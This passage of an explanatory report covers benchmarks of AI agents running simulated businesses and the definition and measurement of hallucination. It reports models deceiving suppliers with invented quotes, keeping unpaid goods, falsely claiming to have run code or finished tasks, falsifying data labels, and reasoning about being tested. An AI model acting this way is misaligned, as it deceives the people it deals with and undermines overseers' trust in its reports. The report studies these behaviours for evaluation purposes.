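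The agents did not always follow the conclusions in their own notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, and a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without checking any. Grok 4.20 noted that it had only enough money for a month. With enough left for six days, it accepted a contract from a client whose jobs had always failed. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and used them to avoid dishonest clients, but in one run it accepted a contract from a client on its blacklist.

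He and colleagues see a gap between reasoning and execution in such cases. Their prompt to the agents may have contributed to this gap. It recommended running several contracts at once, which conflicted with Sonnet's rule, and set out a cycle of commands to repeat every turn. Gemini 3 Flash did little besides repeat this cycle, and it accepted 12 dishonest contracts and failed them all. The researchers interpret this as a lack of reflection, though the model still averaged $394,000.

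Note-taking was the strongest predictor of success in the study, but it wasn't enough on its own. Sonnet took notes more often than GLM-5 and averaged only $103,000. The best amount of history to show an agent differed between models. With 30 turns of history instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds more than doubled, while GPT-5.4 completed contracts at less than half the rate it had managed with 20.

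### Spending now for later returns: CEO-Bench

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a larger business with less predictable finances. An agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and funding research, and it can write programs to analyse the company's database.

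Spending reduces cash at once, but the benefits may take weeks to arrive. Poor service can damage the company's reputation and drive customers away later. The agent cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales, cancellations and social media. Meanwhile, competitors improve their products and customers' preferences change. The score is the cash left at the end, and a run stops if cash falls below zero.

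Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Cash after best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |

The first three were the only models to finish any run with more than $1 million. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in its best run and lost nearly all of it.

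Better models predicted the consequences of their decisions more accurately. In the first weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead with much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. Fable also kept revising its strategy until late in its best run, while Opus became more passive once it had built up a reserve. The researchers also measured planning by counting how often an agent used the word "if" in its notes, which is a much cruder measure.

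In a separate test, Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, and no model finished above its starting balance. The length of the task is therefore not the only difficulty, although 50 days may be too short to recover money spent on research and advertising.

A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules earned $15.8 million, more than any language model. The researchers tried many settings for this program and reported the best, while each agent had to learn about the market during its run. The result shows that the agents missed a profitable and fairly simple strategy, but a program with untested settings might not have beaten them.

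### What simulated profits show

These simulations test whether an agent can handle the consequences of its earlier decisions, which separate short tasks cannot test. However, the final balance combines many abilities in one number. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending simulation, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. An agent that never identifies a dishonest client can end with the same balance as one that identifies the client but ignores its own warning.

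Three runs are also too few to establish reliability. An agent with a one-in-three chance of bankruptcy in each run would survive all three about 30% of the time. CEO-Bench ranks agents by their best run, which hides much of this risk. If bankrupt runs count as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $3.8 million, a third of its best result. All the runs also used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would do in a different market.

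Profit is a poor measure of how much better one agent is than another, because early gains can compound. In YC-Bench, each success with a client reduces the work needed for that client's later contracts. So although Opus 4.6 finished with about 12 times as much money as Sonnet 4.6, it is not necessarily 12 times as good at running a company.

Some profits come from behaviour that would be less successful outside the simulator. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because its simulated suppliers can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. In one run, it reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund requests because the simulator had no clear penalty. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also deceived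 suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. But deception was not always the better strategy. In games where several agents competed, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

CEO-Bench avoids this problem by calculating almost all results with fixed rules, but its scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' simple scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both models acted less often in those scaffolds, which their developers built mainly for programming.

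Agents have done badly so far in tests with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise their own businesses and try to sell to real customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each earned nothing in 72 hours, and almost all chose to pause for most of that time.

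Andon Labs' test lasted three days, which is too short for most new businesses to make a profit, and agents had to find their own customers, which Vending-Bench provides. Profit can also be a misleading score over so short a period. Astra spent little on advertising and sold nothing, yet it came first with an average loss of $89 per business.

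## What counts as a hallucination and how each kind is tested

Most testers define a hallucination as a plausible false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. By that definition, Claude Opus 5 hallucinated when it invented competitors' quotes to bring down a simulated supplier's price. Many people would rather call those quotes lies and keep "hallucination" for mistakes. Researchers disagree about several such borderline cases, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that their choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures.

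In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They treat hallucinations as a special case of error. Unlike a misspelled word, which is also an error, a false answer such as "15 June" doesn't look wrong to readers.

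### The facts, the source and the training data

Testers identify hallucinations by comparing a model's statements with either the real world or a particular source, such as an article the model has to summarise. Agreement with the real world is called factuality, and agreement with the source is called faithfulness. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines the two independently, so a statement can have one without the other. For example, if a newspaper misprints a company's profit, a summary that repeats the misprint is faithful but not factual.

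Researchers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, but they define the terms differently. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input and extrinsic if it adds something the input never mentions. If an article places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, a summary that moves it to Rome contains an intrinsic hallucination. If a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the hallucination is extrinsic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for anything that contradicts the input or lacks support in it, which would include the rainforest claim, and "extrinsic" for statements that are inconsistent with the model's training data.

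Bang and colleagues also argue that a factual error is not always a hallucination. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024. They do not count it as a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. In another of their examples, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. They count the answer "Paris" as a hallucination, even though it is factually correct, because it contradicts the document.

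They separate the two problems because each needs a different remedy. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces how much a model invents but doesn't add to its knowledge. Supplying recent documents can correct outdated knowledge.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. A model that describes the shop's collection of novels must have made it up. Their software generates new questions for each test so that models cannot memorise the answers. However, their definition of hallucination excludes any statement that some part of the training data supports, so a model could repeat a popular myth without hallucinating.

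Two widely cited surveys from 2023 count false statements about the world as hallucinations. For most users, this definition is more useful than one based on consistency with the training data, since a wrong answer is no more helpful when it matches that data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) criticizes the division of hallucinations into unfaithful and unfactual ones because it confuses the source of an error, such as a misread prompt or a gap in knowledge, with the standard used to judge it.

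### Six hard cases

The table applies the two standards to cases on which definitions tend to disagree.

| Case | Hallucination when judged against the facts? | Hallucination when judged against the source or training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip, such as 17 × 24 = 418 | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated fact | Yes | No |
| True statement missing from the source | No | Yes |
| Fiction on request | No | No |
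| Lucky guess that is correct | No | Yes |
| Deliberate lie | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers would not count the arithmetic slip as a hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues count a similar error. They asked models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination because the word is in the prompt. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks for agents, has separate categories for hallucinations, failures of logic, and unchecked guesses. The same slip could therefore raise the hallucination rate on one test but not on another.

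Whether invented content counts as a hallucination depends on what the user asked for. A model that invents a treaty for a novelist who wants one has answered well, but it hallucinates if it later cites that treaty in a history essay. For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* considers only tasks where users expect accuracy, such as summaries and factual questions.

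A grader cannot tell from one correct answer whether the model knew it or guessed, but asking the same question several times often reveals guessing, as the three different birthdays show.

Lies and mistakes can look identical in a model's output, but their rates don't necessarily change together, so a single "truthfulness" score can hide a change in either. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate inputs, which means describing material it never received. But the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed an operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) to assert something it knew was false, if it judged the harm to be low.

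### Answers checked against a document

In the simplest tests of faithfulness, the tester gives the model a document containing all the information it needs. Suppose the document is a set of minutes: "The board met on 4 May and approved a budget of £2 million. Two members voted against." A model summarises it as "On 4 May, the board approved a £2 million budget by a large majority." The grader compares each statement with the minutes and finds support for the date, the approval and the sum, but not for "a large majority". The minutes do not give the number of votes in favour, and on a board of five the vote would have been three to two.

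FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, judges each answer as a whole, so one unsupported claim makes the answer fail. Each of its 1,719 prompts combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request and an instruction to rely only on the document. Judge models from three developers first reject answers that do not properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers. The benchmark averages their verdicts because a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

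A test of faithfulness to a source document must also reject unhelpful answers, because a model that copied one sentence from every document would be perfectly faithful but almost useless.

The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that tests only summarisation. Every model summarises the same documents, and Vectara trained a smaller model to judge whether each summary is consistent with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that it judges inconsistent. Vectara also publishes the share of documents that each model summarised, because a model could lower its hallucination rate by not summarising the difficult ones.

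Other tests give more detail than a pass or a fail. In RAGTruth, people marked the individual words that the source did not support. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* uses RAGTruth together with the three HalluLens tasks, because neither benchmark covers both unfaithful answers and invented knowledge.

Contradictions are usually easier to detect than additions. Software can check whether one text follows from another, and a summary that says "Rome" where the article says "Paris" clearly does not. Whether an addition counts as a hallucination depends more on how strict the grader is. A summary of an article about Paris might call it the capital of France although the article never does. A strict grader would fail the summary, while a lenient one would accept the addition as common knowledge. Hallucination rates can therefore differ between leaderboards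 even for identical summaries.

A high score on these tests means a model reports its source accurately, even if the source is wrong. A doctor wants this from a summary of a patient's letter, but a model that faithfully summarised a fraudulent study would also score full marks.

### Long answers checked claim by claim

A model's biography of a scientist may contain dozens of statements, so labeling the whole text true or false is a poor measure of its accuracy. FActScore (2023) splits such texts into atomic claims, each containing one fact, and checks every claim against Wikipedia. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and discovered radium in 1901." It contains five claims: the birthplace, the birth year, the prizes, the discovery and its date. The date should be 1898, so four of the five claims are correct. The factual precision is 80%, and the hallucination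 rate, here the share of wrong claims, is 20%.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer version of the method. GPT-4.1 extracts the claims, a search program finds ten relevant passages of 100 words each, and GPT-4.1-mini decides whether the passages support each claim. A true claim missing from those passages would count as a hallucination.

A model can improve its precision by making fewer claims. Suppose model A makes 20 claims about Curie and 16 are correct, while model B makes only its five highest-confidence claims and all are correct. Model B has higher precision, 100% against 80%, but its reader learns 11 fewer facts.

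LongFact, a benchmark that Google DeepMind published in 2024 with 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, uses a score that also rewards completeness. The tester chooses a number K of correct facts that a reader would want. If an answer contains S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

| | Model A | Model B |
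|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 16 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1 with K = 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| F1 with K = 5 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Model A is better for someone who wants 20 facts, and model B is better for someone who wants five. The formula can't be used to determine which model is better overall, but using it requires the tester to state how much detail the answer should contain.

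Developers face the same problem when they train a model to be accurate. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 if a second model found no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. The model could have earned this reward by writing almost nothing, but its long answers kept nearly the same number of correct claims while their hallucination rate fell by 39.3%. When the team instead rewarded the share of claims that were correct, the hallucination rate fell less, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. The researchers report the original model's hallucination rate as 76.2% in one place and 61.9% in another, so the relative improvement is more informative than the rates.

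Leading models make far fewer errors in ordinary conversations. Aigazine, an online magazine, summarises the figures in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which come from thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
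| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both columns can be accurate. A response with eight claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, has a 6% chance of containing an error. But the apparent progress depends on which column is used and which earlier model is the baseline. GPT-5.2 had 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.

OpenAI has tested its newest models on conversations in which users had flagged an error. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures: whether the new answer contains any error, and whether it repeats the flagged one. The first is more informative, because a model can avoid an old mistake and make a new one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at very low reasoning effort.

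### When one model checks another

In most of these tests, a language model does the checking, and even small grading errors matter when the tested models make few false claims. If a grader catches every false claim but also rejects 2% of the true ones, a model with 1% false claims appears to have about 3%, and a model with 2% appears to have about 4%. The better model makes half as many false claims but appears to make only a quarter fewer.

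LongFact's automatic grader, which looks up each claim with Google Search, agreed with human graders on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements and found that the automatic grader was right in 76. The human labels therefore contained many errors, so a model's agreement with them doesn't directly measure its accuracy.

Search helps a grader model catch errors it might otherwise share with the model it is judging. OpenAI gave its grader for GPT-5.2 access to the web, according to Aigazine. Using several graders can also reduce errors. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* describes earlier work in which majority votes among language models detected hallucinations better than small models such as Llama 3 8B did.

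Outsiders can judge a grader only if the developer describes the test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had given "barely any details about the evaluation" behind the internal benchmark on which Astra's hallucination rate fell to 4.2%. They noted that OpenAI had not even disclosed the number of test questions. With 100 questions, a rate of about 4% would mean four errors, and chance alone could easily change that number to two or seven.

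### What search access changes

A search tool helps most with outdated and obscure facts. A model that looks up the latest Olympics, for example, no longer depends on how recent its training data is. Search does little for arithmetic errors, for which a calculator is better. It can also make a summary less faithful, because the model may add true facts that are not in the document.

Search can also introduce new errors, because the model has to choose a reliable page and report it accurately. A wrong answer may then come from misreading a source rather than from a gap in the model's memory. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on poor search results. In one, altered results led models to give up correct answers they could produce from memory. In another, models with poor search results sometimes did worse than models with no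 search.

A hallucination rate measured with search is weak evidence of how often the same model hallucinates without it. The search tool can also fail, in which case the test is whether the model reports the failure.

### Agents' false reports

An agent's log gives testers a complete record of what happened, which ordinary factual questions do not. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations in planning, in tool use and in "perception" (reading results). *Agent-Diff* has categories for false claims about actions and about outcomes. An agent booking the trip to Lisbon could make all five kinds of error.

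| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Planning | The agent bases its plan on a late check-in that no source mentions. |
| Tool use | It enters an invented customer number. |
| Perception | The page shows a non-refundable rate, and it reports free cancellation. |
| Action | It says that it emailed the hotel, but the log contains no email. |
| Outcome | It reports that the room is booked although the payment failed. |

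Finding where an error started is harder than detecting it, because an agent may invent a fact early in a long task, rely on it for hours and make a visibly false statement only at the end. *AgentHallu* (2026) uses the logs of 693 agent runs to test how well 13 language models can identify where and why the hallucination arose.

In April 2025, a study by the research lab Transluce drew wide attention to models falsely claiming to have taken actions. It examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. In one case, the model said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro. When users challenged such claims, it often made up more details to defend them. Transluce suggested that this could be partly because the model had lost access to its reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked how it had obtained a number, it could not look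 back, so it gave a plausible account instead.

Sethi and colleagues deliberately created the conditions for such inventions. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance or the number of items in stock. The software forced the model to call the tool, which always returned something useless. If the balance came back as "#Zx!!", an honest model would say that the service had returned an unreadable value. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, either by inventing one, such as $4,182.30, or by repeating "#Zx!!" as the balance. They also counted it as dishonest if the model declined for a false reason, such as claiming to have no access to balances.

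Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025. Given instructions typical of a business product, it responded dishonestly to 14.1% of the 688 requests within the tools' stated purpose. Each row in the table covers 86 requests, except the last, which covers 172 because it combines two types of failure.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| The word "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | 45.3% |
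| Garbled characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Nothing | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Error message or time-out | 0% |

The model was always honest when the tool reported an error. It failed only when the tool reported success and the model had to detect the problem itself. This suggests that the model usually did not detect the failure, so "dishonest" may be too strong a word. The rate also combines harmless responses, such as a bank balance of "#Zx!!" that a customer can see is wrong, with dangerous ones, such as a balance of $4,182.30 that a customer would probably believe.

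Adding one sentence to the instructions cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. The sentence required the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard instructions in nine popular scaffolds and found that none covered what the model should do when a tool fails. Developers could therefore prevent many of these errors without a better model.

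A larger Gemini model graded the responses, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on 30 of them. The two agreed on 94.4% of the responses that were within the tools' purpose, which must be 17 out of 18 given the sample size. With so few responses, the grader's true accuracy could be about 80%. The difference between 45.3% and 0% is too large for such errors to explain, but the ranking of the types in between is less certain.

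OpenAI runs a similar test on its newest models. It gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the final message doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. A second test, on coding tasks, counts misleading statements about completed actions, checks, access to tools or work that is supposedly still running. GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as Astra.

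On slightly revised versions of the two tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were nearly 16 and 8 times those of GPT-6 Sol. These ratios do not show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra, because the tests had changed. OpenAI chose coding tasks that provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its own products use to discourage it, so users should see much lower rates.

Anthropic also found Claude Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's tests of how honestly models summarise their coding work gave a dishonesty rate of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test probably concentrates on sessions where something went wrong, since few programmers would have used Sonnet 4.6 if two thirds of its everyday summaries had been dishonest.

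A grader that only checks whether the actions a model reports appear in the log will miss some deceptions. For example, OpenAI tests for a behaviour it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The tool call in such a case is real, so the report would pass that check.

The log also doesn't show whether a false report was a mistake or a lie. Testers can investigate this by changing the model's motive while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated study of the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt included a statement that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. If the false labels had been random mistakes, about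 34 of those runs should have contained one. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims.

Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rate strong evidence of honesty because the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. In about half of all samples at the highest effort setting, its reasoning included the possibility that it was in one.

To approximate ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn for every task. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstated success or confidence, in 13.6% of Astra's turns and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These flags also cover behaviour unrelated to honesty, so the rate of false reports must be lower. Astra's flag rate was about 30% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, a far smaller gap than the fourfold and tenfold differences on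 the tests OpenAI designed to provoke false reports.

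## Guessing, abstaining and the hallucination rate

Testers can compare an agent's report with its log, but a model that answers from memory leaves no such record. Testers therefore ask it short factual questions and count its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in which it declines to answer or says it does not know. Developers and journalists usually reduce these counts to one "hallucination rate". The same answers can give a rate of 9% or 90%, depending on what the tester divides by.

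### Short questions with one right answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions, each with a single short answer that should not change over time. A second model compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Most are questions that an OpenAI model had answered incorrectly before they were added to the set, so error rates on SimpleQA are much higher than in everyday use.

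A one-fact answer is easier to check than a biography. Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. None of the titles was correct, and the actual year was 2001, so a grader can quickly mark all three answers wrong.

If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to hallucinate. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates, corrected or dropped doubtful answers, and balanced the topics.

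*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applied the format to professional knowledge. Its 6,000 questions came from academic and industry sources and covered 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that abstained on everything would score 0 and one that got everything wrong would score −100.

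### One set of answers, three rates

Let R be the number of questions a model answers correctly, W the number it answers wrongly, and N the number on which it abstains. Testers use three ratios:

wrong over all = W / (R + W + N)

wrong over attempted = W / (R + W)

wrong over not correct = W / (W + N)

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
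| Right | 60 | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Abstained | 10 | 45 | 1 |
| Wrong over all | 30% | 10% | 9% |
| Wrong over attempted | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Wrong over not correct | 75% | 18% | 90% |

Model C gives the fewest wrong answers and is right on twice as many questions as B. But it is the worst of the three by the last ratio, at 90%, because it abstained on only one of the ten questions it could not answer correctly.

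"Wrong over all" is the rate to use for estimating how many false answers to expect. "Wrong over attempted" is more useful to a reader who already has an answer and wonders whether to believe it. "Wrong over not correct" measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than abstaining, when it lacks the right answer. It is the easiest of the three to misunderstand, but it shows a tendency that the other two can obscure. Suppose B and C were given 100 much harder questions, each knew the answers to only 20, and their "wrong over not correct" rates stayed the same. B would give about 15 wrong answers and C would give 72. C looks reliable on the easier test mainly because it knows so much of the material.

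A model can improve all three ratios by abstaining. If it abstained on 99 of 100 questions and answered the other correctly, its hallucination rate would be zero. Testers should therefore report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, alongside whichever ratio they use.

Artificial Analysis uses "wrong over not correct", which divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not answer correctly, and its rates have caused confusion. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. No model can be right on 54% of questions and wrong on 88%. With the correct formula, the model misses 46 of every 100 questions and answers 88% of those wrongly. That is about 40 wrong answers,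 which fits the net score of 13 in the same article. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* correctly explains that Gemini 3 Flash's 91% rate does not mean that 91% of its answers are false.

### AA-Omniscience in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also includes partial answers in the denominator, which count as neither right nor wrong. The table combines partial answers with abstentions and gives all figures per 100 questions. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

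| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Wrong over not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 65–79 | 12–21 | 9–14 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Some of these values follow from others. Fable's net score is 67 and its accuracy is 79%, so it must have answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a rate of 50%. Its accuracy a therefore satisfies a − 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.48, which makes a about 65%. Astra's range is based on its rank. Artificial Analysis places its accuracy second only to Fable 5.2's, so it lies between Opus 5.5's and Fable's.

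Opus has a lower hallucination rate than Fable but gave about five more wrong answers per 100 questions. It abstained nearly twice as often and answered fewer questions correctly. Argon has by far the lowest rate among these models and left about half of the questions without a full answer.

Some reports give Carbon's hallucination rate as 11% and others as 4.2%. Both figures are consistent with Artificial Analysis' results, where the rate is 11% at high effort and rounds to 4% at medium effort, the lowest on the leaderboard. The 58% accuracy was measured at high effort, so it corresponds to the 11% rate, not the 4.2% rate.

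At high effort, Carbon's hallucination rate is almost three times Argon's, but Carbon got only two or three more questions wrong per 100, and it got ten more right.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, and all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Scores have risen greatly since then. Fable's score of 67 comes from a version without the easiest of the old questions, so the real gain is probably larger than the difference in scores. Google's models improved mainly by abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got about 40 questions in 100 wrong and abstained on five or six, while Argon got two wrong and abstained on about 50. The two question sets differ, but not by enough to explain this change.

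Using "wrong over not correct" in a ranking can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly and makes no additional errors. In the firm's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and 100% minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Fable therefore gets 7.9 points for its accuracy and about 2.14 for abstaining on 43% of the questions it did not answer correctly, or 10.04 in all. If a new version gave right answers in place of abstentions on 1% of all questions, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12/21 to 12/20, or 60%, and its total would fall to 10.00. If those right answers had replaced wrong ones instead, the total would have risen to 10.25.

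### How pretraining leads to false answers

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published an explanation of why language models guess. They argue that some false answers are unavoidable in a model that has only been pretrained, and that the usual way of scoring models then discourages developers from removing them.

The argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. A model that wrote only true statements of a certain kind would have to give them higher probabilities than false ones, and anyone could use those probabilities to sort true statements from false. So if the training data contain too little information to sort such statements correctly, a model trained on that data will write some false ones.

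To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues define a sorting test. Half of its examples are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The model's probabilities do the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. If V is the number of valid statements and m is the share of examples that this rule sorts wrongly, then

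share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. For the model, δ is the gap between how often it writes statements to which it gives a probability above 1/E and how often those statements occur in the source of its training data.

Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training data. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so m is 1/2. No date exceeds the cut-off, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which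 is also about 99.7%.

This result requires δ to be small, and the pretraining penalty of −log p tends to keep it small. If the model's probabilities above the cut-off were too high as a group, scaling them all down would reduce the average penalty, and training should already have made such a simple correction. The proof also assumes error-free training data. Real training data contain many errors, which should make the model's error rate higher still.

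Most facts appear in the training data, but not thousands of times. For these, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Einstein's appears in many texts, but another person's may appear only in one obituary. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears exactly once, a well-calibrated model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

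The full theorem applies to arbitrary facts, which no pattern could help a model to guess. With s as the share of facts seen once, and N as the number of training examples, it states that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20%, 364 wrong dates, perfect calibration and a billion examples, the minimum is 18.9%. With a million examples, it is 7.7%, so the rule of thumb works well only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model could keep its error rate close to s, so the minimum cannot be raised by much.

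Hallucinations also have causes other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although spelling follows a simple rule. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and reliably counts one D. Models also give false answers when they repeat falsehoods from their training data, or when they are asked questions that no computer could answer in a reasonable time, such as how to decrypt a well-encrypted message.

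### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

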